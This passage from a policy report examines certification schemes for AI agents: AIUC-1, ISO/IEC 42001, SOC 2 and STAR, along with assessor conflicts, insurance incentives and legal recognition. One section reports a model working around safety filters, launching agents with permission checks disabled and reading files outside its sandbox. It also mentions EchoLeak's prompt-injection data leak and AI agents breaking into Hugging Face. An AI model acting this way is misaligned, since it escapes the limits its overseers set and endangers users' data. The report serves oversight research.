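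Insurers are best placed to collect this evidence because they know which customers hold certificates and which make claims. They could learn most by comparing similar companies before and after certification. AIUC could provide a quicker answer by publishing how often new attacks succeed against each agent at the start of certification and again after the vendor's fixes. That would show whether the process makes agents harder to deceive, but not how much money it saves.

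### Weaknesses in products from certified companies

Individual cases can show what a certificate failed to rule out, but not whether certification reduces breaches, because nobody knows how many similar incidents it prevented.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. As Cross explains, it let an attacker extract data through indirect prompt injection without any action by the user. Researchers demonstrated the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025, and no theft through it is known. Microsoft's cloud services had held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for years, and those certificates could remain valid because they cover how a company manages security. Microsoft 365 reached Level 2 of STAR for AI five months after the disclosure, so EchoLeak doesn't show whether that assessment would have found the flaw.

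Rehberger's attack on Claude Code came after Anthropic had listed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the STAR registry. The attack doesn't contradict the certificate, because an auditor for that standard would give Anthropic credit for hiring an outside firm to attack the product but would have no reason to repeat the attacks or invent better ones.

Anthropic has also disclosed problems that did not involve an attacker. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, it found rare cases in which the model, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outside tester separately found the model reading files beyond its sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity. A test of 5,000 attempts could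 easily miss behaviour that occurs in fewer than 0.01% of responses, since the test's upper bound is 0.06%.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face caused more serious harm, but certificates for OpenAI's commercial services would probably not have covered them because the agents were part of an internal test.

There appears to be no public record of a serious loss caused by an agent that held an AIUC-1 certificate at the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is small. If 50 certified agents had each run for a year without a serious loss, the upper bound on the yearly rate of serious losses would be 5.8%, the same as for 50 passed tests. The public also hears only about losses that someone notices and reports, whereas a tester sees every failure.

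## Who pays and accredits the assessors, and what a certificate counts for in law

Buyers rarely see an agent's failed tests, so they depend on the assessor to report failures honestly and to refuse a certificate when the failures are serious. But the vendor pays the assessor and often chooses it. Each scheme therefore needs someone to supervise the assessor, and AIUC-1 differs most from the older schemes in this supervision.

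### Who supervises the assessors

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who examines the vendor | Who approves the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | ISO and IEC | A certification body | An accreditation body |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | An accounting firm | State licensing boards; other accounting firms review its work |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | CSA, for the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) | A certification body or accounting firm | The same bodies as for ISO or SOC 2, under additional rules from CSA |
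| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC for the tests, an audit firm for the controls | AIUC approves the audit firm; no outside body approves AIUC |

For an ISO certificate, an accreditation body such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain assesses the certification body, which assesses the vendor. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001 Responsible AI Governance in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* explains that this oversight is meant to ensure that certification bodies are competent and independent. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so an unaccredited company can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer should check a certificate for an accreditation body's mark.

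Since July 2025, the standard ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate an audit's length. It also forbids a certification body to advise these clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk (ISO, 2025). The body may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses with generic content and check beforehand whether a client is ready for the audit.

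If an auditor finds that nobody at the refund agent's vendor reviews complaints, the auditor can report the gap but cannot design a review procedure, because the auditor's firm would then be auditing its own design a year later.

The standard also requires certification bodies to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' revenue. This insurance covers damage that results when a certified client fails to meet ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability cover, so it would be of little use to a shop whose agent paid a fraudster.

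India's accreditation body, NABCB, has published the form it uses to check certification bodies against these rules, called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certification body lists its documents and fills in its part of a checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. The form has space for two rounds of replies. This review covers paperwork, but accreditation bodies generally also watch a certification body carry out an audit.

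In the United States, state boards license the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports. Another accounting firm reviews each firm's work, normally every three years. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help these reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor chosen and paid by the vendor it audits.

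AICPA is also revising the criteria that SOC 2 auditors apply and is taking public comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

STAR for AI relies on these two systems to supervise its assessors. A certification body that assesses a vendor against the AICM already answers to an accreditation body for its ISO work, and an accounting firm answers to its licensing board. CSA writes the rules for the AI controls and runs the registry, so it has more control over the AI part of the assessment than any outside body.

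AIUC-1 has no equivalent of ANAB. AIUC approves the auditors, starting with provisional accreditation. Sensiba says that full accreditation follows a "witness audit", the usual term for an audit in which the approving body observes the auditor at work. Accreditation bodies use the same method, but AIUC also earns money from each certificate.

Several of these auditors have strong credentials outside AIUC-1. Schellman was the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI holds accreditations for that standard from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. These accreditations are good evidence of a firm's general competence, but they do not mean that ANAB or UKAS supervises its AIUC-1 audits, which is easy to overlook when the logos appear on the same page.

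### The objection to AIUC's several roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

The conflict is clearest in the fees. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC's founders, the vendor that builds the agent pays AIUC a five- to six-figure fee every year, depending on the product's size and capabilities. The vendor has little reason to pay for another year if AIUC refuses a certificate, but may renew and also buy insurance if AIUC grants one.

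The audit firms face similar pressure. Zeltser notes that the vendor chooses its auditor, and that auditors compete for repeat business. He believes promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports. AIUC's control of the technical tests helps here, because a vendor that dislikes its results cannot hire a more lenient tester and still obtain AIUC-1.

AIUC writes the standard with its consortium, which KPMG says has more than 250 security leaders as members. Many of them work for companies that buy agents, so they have a reason to want a demanding standard. But some members may also want certificates for their own products, and AIUC still decides who passes.

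Another conflict arises before testing begins. AIUC compares a prospective client's safeguards with the standard before signing a contract, and sometimes helps close the gaps. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that one client had only two or three employees when they started, and that AIUC worked closely with it to put the required security measures in place and fix the problems that testing found.

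Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body could not do this for an ISO/IEC 42001 client. Schellman describes itself as only an assessor, not a consultant, in its AIUC-1 work. AIUC, however, runs the technical tests.

AIUC's help probably made that small client's product safer, and a company with three employees may not be able to afford a separate consultant. But the help also raises doubts about the certificate as evidence. If AIUC's staff recommend a filter for the refund agent and AIUC's testers then attack it, the testers have a reason to hope the filter works. They may also overlook the same attacks their colleagues did. AIUC itself advised the Financial Stability Board that "functionally independent personnel" should review high-risk uses of AI.

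An outside accreditation body could reduce the problem by assessing AIUC against ISO/IEC 17065, which sets rules for bodies that certify products. To be accredited, AIUC would have to stop advising the clients it certifies, or leave the certification decision to another organisation.

### Whether losses would fall on AIUC

AIUC's founders say that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Co-founder Rune Kvist contrasts this with Moody's, a credit-rating agency that had only its reputation at stake when the bonds it rated went bad. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organisation whose UL mark appears on electrical goods. Insurers funded it because they were paying for fires caused by faulty wiring. The interviewer is sympathetic to the argument and has invested in AIUC.

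How convincing this is depends on how AIUC earns money from each policy. AIUC does not pay the claims. Its founders planned for it to become a managing general agent, which designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Those insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so it would receive much less, or nothing, after large losses.

Later reports broadly fit this plan. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC keeps a commission on premiums, possibly with a further commission that depends on losses. The exact division of commission does not appear to be public. Mindgard also names Beazley as an insurer behind the policies. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the coding platform Lovable obtained an AIUC-1 certificate with underwriting from Lloyd's, the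 London insurance market.

An invented example shows why the division matters. A vendor pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and $100,000 a year for an insurance policy. AIUC's testers miss a weakness that adds a 5% chance each year of a $1 million claim, or an average of $50,000 a year.

| What AIUC receives from the policy | Average yearly cost to AIUC of missing the weakness |
|---|---|
| A fixed percentage of the premium | Nothing |
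| 20% of the insurer's profit across many policies | Up to $10,000 |
| The whole premium, with AIUC paying every claim | $50,000 |

If AIUC is paid a fixed commission, the founders' argument fails, because AIUC earns the same however many claims there are. If it gets a share of the profit, it could lose money, but at most a fifth of the certification fee it would lose by turning the vendor away. It loses even less if the policies are already making a loss, because its share usually can't fall below zero. Only an insurer that pays the claims bears the full cost of the weakness.

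Kvist adds that after heavy losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. That risk is a stronger incentive than the commission. But serious claims against agents may be rare and take years to settle, and AIUC could issue many certificates in the meantime. Insurance is also optional, and if a certified vendor has no policy, its agent's losses don't reduce AIUC's commission.

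The best version of the argument therefore relies on insurers. They can demand the test results, compare them with claims, and insist on harder tests if certified agents lead to costly claims. It is uncertain whether they will, because cyber insurers learned to price risk but not to make their customers reduce it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' safeguards.

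CSIS, an American policy research organisation, attributes much of the present difficulty to insurers' lack of information. They can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. AIUC's tests could supply some of this information, which would be an improvement on cyber insurance. AIUC could also make its incentive more credible by publishing its commission terms, or by agreeing to pay the first part of every claim itself.

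### Credit ratings and privacy seals

Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The agencies also advised on how to build securities that would earn a high rating, much as AIUC helps clients meet its standard. The commission that investigated the crisis for the US Congress found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

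The comparison is imperfect, and one difference favours AIUC. A bank could threaten to go to a rival agency, but a vendor can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from anyone else. This protection may weaken if other standards appear, because a vendor could then choose whichever was easiest for its agent to pass. Mindgard thinks NIST is the organisation most likely to produce a competing standard.

A closer precedent is TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites and online services, including cloud services. It told the public that it re-examined every company with a seal each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and 2013. People who saw the seals during those years could not tell which companies TRUSTe had re-examined. TRUSTe agreed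 to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

Weak checks can also attract untrustworthy customers. The economist Benjamin Edelman used a security company's ratings of websites' conduct to compare sites with and without TRUSTe's seal. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal than honest ones, which could do without it, and they could get it easily. The same could happen with agents if certificates were cheap and the tests easy. AIUC-1's quarterly attacks make this less likely if some vendors fail them, but AIUC does not seem to publish how many do.

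### Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

One remedy is to keep private assessors but stop the companies they assess from choosing and paying them. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

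These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It also concerned quantities that a second auditor could easily measure again, whereas attacks on an agent can give different results each time.

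AIUC-1 and STAR for AI could adopt part of this arrangement without new law. Vendors would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign each vendor an auditor, and a second firm would repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

### Government-licensed verifiers

Others want governments to license the assessors. In the leading proposals, the government sets safety outcomes, and licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to certify AI developers against them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* attributes early versions to the scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

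Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers can be closer to the technology and update their methods faster. A government licence would also provide the outside supervision that AIUC lacks, since the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe systems.

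Legislators had taken up the idea in several places by late 2026.

| Place | Proposal or law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California | SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut | A pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs | Enacted in spring 2026 |
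| Virginia | A study of the IVO model by a state commission | Ordered |

Most of these proposals concern companies that develop the most advanced models, so they would not apply to a small vendor of refund agents. They matter for agents mainly as examples of how a private certificate could gain legal force. Under Fathom's proposal, a certificate would create a "rebuttable presumption" that the company had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would assume the company had met that standard unless the injured person proved otherwise. Connecticut's law also lets a certificate help a company in court without shielding it completely.

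AI Frontiers objects that the developer would typically still select and pay the verifier. A licence makes gross negligence riskier for a verifier, but a slightly lenient verifier may keep both its licence and its clients. Protection from lawsuits would make the problem worse, because the developer would be paying for that protection as well as for a logo.

ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposes that the government itself examine the most advanced developers. Accredited private verifiers might add to these examinations later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Government examination would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the government would need to hire enough experts, and extending the examinations to thousands of ordinary agents would be very expensive.

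### Compulsory liability insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring companies to carry liability insurance for harm their AI might cause. Insurers would have their own capital at risk, so they would want accurate assessments even if developers preferred flattering ones. They could also refuse to cover weak systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has republished the essay.

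LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the AI companies, which often know best how to reduce the risk cheaply. Companies can divide responsibility among themselves by contract, as a shop and its vendor might for improper refunds. LawAI makes an exception for harm to outsiders, such as people whose records an agent leaks, because they have no contract to negotiate.

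Insurers may also fund improvements that no single customer would pay for. A LawAI article gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all of them. Similarly, an insurer that covers 200 agent vendors using the same model would benefit from funding research into a weakness they share. The article's author discloses working for AIUC, which would probably gain customers if insurance became compulsory.

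Compulsory insurance would also have weaknesses. An insurer has a reason to prevent harm only if the law makes its customer pay for it. Every policy also has a limit. If a vendor has $5 million of cover and few other assets, others would bear most of the cost of a $500 million disaster. Insurers would also still need someone to inspect the agent. CSIS favours licensed verifiers for this reason, which suggests that the two proposals would work better together, with the insurer choosing the verifier.

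### Where private certificates stand in law

Certificates for agents have much less legal force than these proposals would give them. As of December 2026, none of the four public frameworks below treats a private certificate as enough on its own.

| Framework | Whom it binds | Effect of a private certificate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use such systems in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supports compliance but does not satisfy the duty |
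| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nobody | Does not affect any duty, because the initiative creates none |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that hold US federal agencies' information | Supports an application but does not replace authorisation |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody; it is voluntary | Supports a claim to follow the framework; does not affect legal duties |

### The EU AI Act

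The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and essential public services. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the shop and its vendor must still make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, even if its software were almost the same as the refund agent's.

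The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, designated by a national authority.

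The EU's legal procedure for a hiring agent therefore involves less outside checking than AIUC-1 does. However, a provider that signs a false declaration can face an investigation and a large fine, whereas a vendor that fails AIUC-1 loses a certificate.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard for the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with the safety and rights of people affected by a product.

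AIUC-1 does not create the presumption either. Mindgard notes that the certificate cannot by itself demonstrate compliance, though much of the work overlaps. The hiring agent's vendor could put its AIUC-1 test results in its technical file as evidence of resistance to attack, but it would still have to address matters such as training data quality separately. The Act also lets certain EU cybersecurity certificates create a presumption that a system meets its cybersecurity requirements, but neither AIUC-1 nor STAR for AI belongs to the EU's certification system.

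The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned for and documented in the first assessment. This requirement resembles AIUC-1's rule on important changes, but it has legal force. A vendor that expects to replace its model every few months has good reason to describe those changes in advance.

Providers of most high-risk systems must also register them in an EU database that the public can search. Each entry includes the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, the countries where it is available and a copy of the declaration of conformity. Providers must also register systems that fall within a listed use but that they consider exempt. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

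Unlike the STAR registry, the EU database will include products that their providers would have preferred not to list. But a security team will learn much less from it, because an entry has no equivalent of the 320 answers in CSA's AI questionnaire and no results from attacks.

### American federal rules

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led agent standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It does not certify agents or keep a registry of them, so a vendor can't be "NIST certified" under it.

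NIST's work can become binding when another public body requires it. The leading example for cloud services is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. In its traditional process, an accredited independent assessor examines the service against NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A vendor that sells an agent to a federal agency as a cloud service generally has to go through FedRAMP, even if it holds private certificates.

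The provider hires and pays the FedRAMP assessor, as in the private schemes. But the agency that makes the decision will also suffer if the service fails, so it has a reason to read the assessment critically. Nobody in the AIUC-1 process is in quite the same position.

A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can shorten the work, because the provider already has many of the safeguards and much of the evidence. FedRAMP 20x, an overhaul that began in 2025, aims to build on commercial security frameworks and replace much of the written documentation with automated checks. These checks bring it closer to the third approach to certifying agents, which uses evidence from the running system.

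FedRAMP authorisation covers the cloud service, so it resembles STAR for cloud more than AIUC-1. NIST did not write its catalogue for agents, though it has been drafting versions for AI systems, including agents. Until an agency requires those versions, a federal buyer worried about prompt injection should ask for separate test results.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The advice includes restricting an agent's tools and access, and choosing points where a person must approve an action.

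The framework is voluntary and does not require a certificate. An AIUC-1 report would be useful evidence that a vendor had followed the technical advice. It would be weaker evidence about the shop, which must decide what the agent can access and train staff not to approve its requests without reading them. Organisations in Singapore remain legally responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework.

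### Contracts and courts

A certificate can matter in a private dispute even where no regulator recognises it. In an American negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A vendor could present its AIUC-1 certificate as evidence that it did, but the court would not have to accept it. The other side could use the test report behind the certificate to show that the vendor knew about a weakness and did not fix it.

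A certificate helps less where a company is responsible regardless of how much care it took. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A certificate would not have made the chatbot's information correct.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive that covers software. An injured person will have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Evidence of careful management, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, will therefore be a poor defence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by individuals, so it would not help a shop recover an improper refund.

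Certifiers can face claims as well. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The ruling shows that a certifier can't always avoid responsibility on the grounds that it examined a management system and not the product. However, the case concerned medical devices under EU law, and a court might treat a voluntary certificate for an agent differently.

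For most buyers, the contract is the simplest way to give a certificate legal effect. The shop can require its vendor to keep the AIUC-1 certificate, share each quarterly test report and give notice before changing the model. The contract should also say what happens after a failed test, because Mindgard found no published AIUC procedure for repairs or a grace period. It could, for example, require the vendor to switch off the agent's payment tool until a retest shows the fault is fixed.
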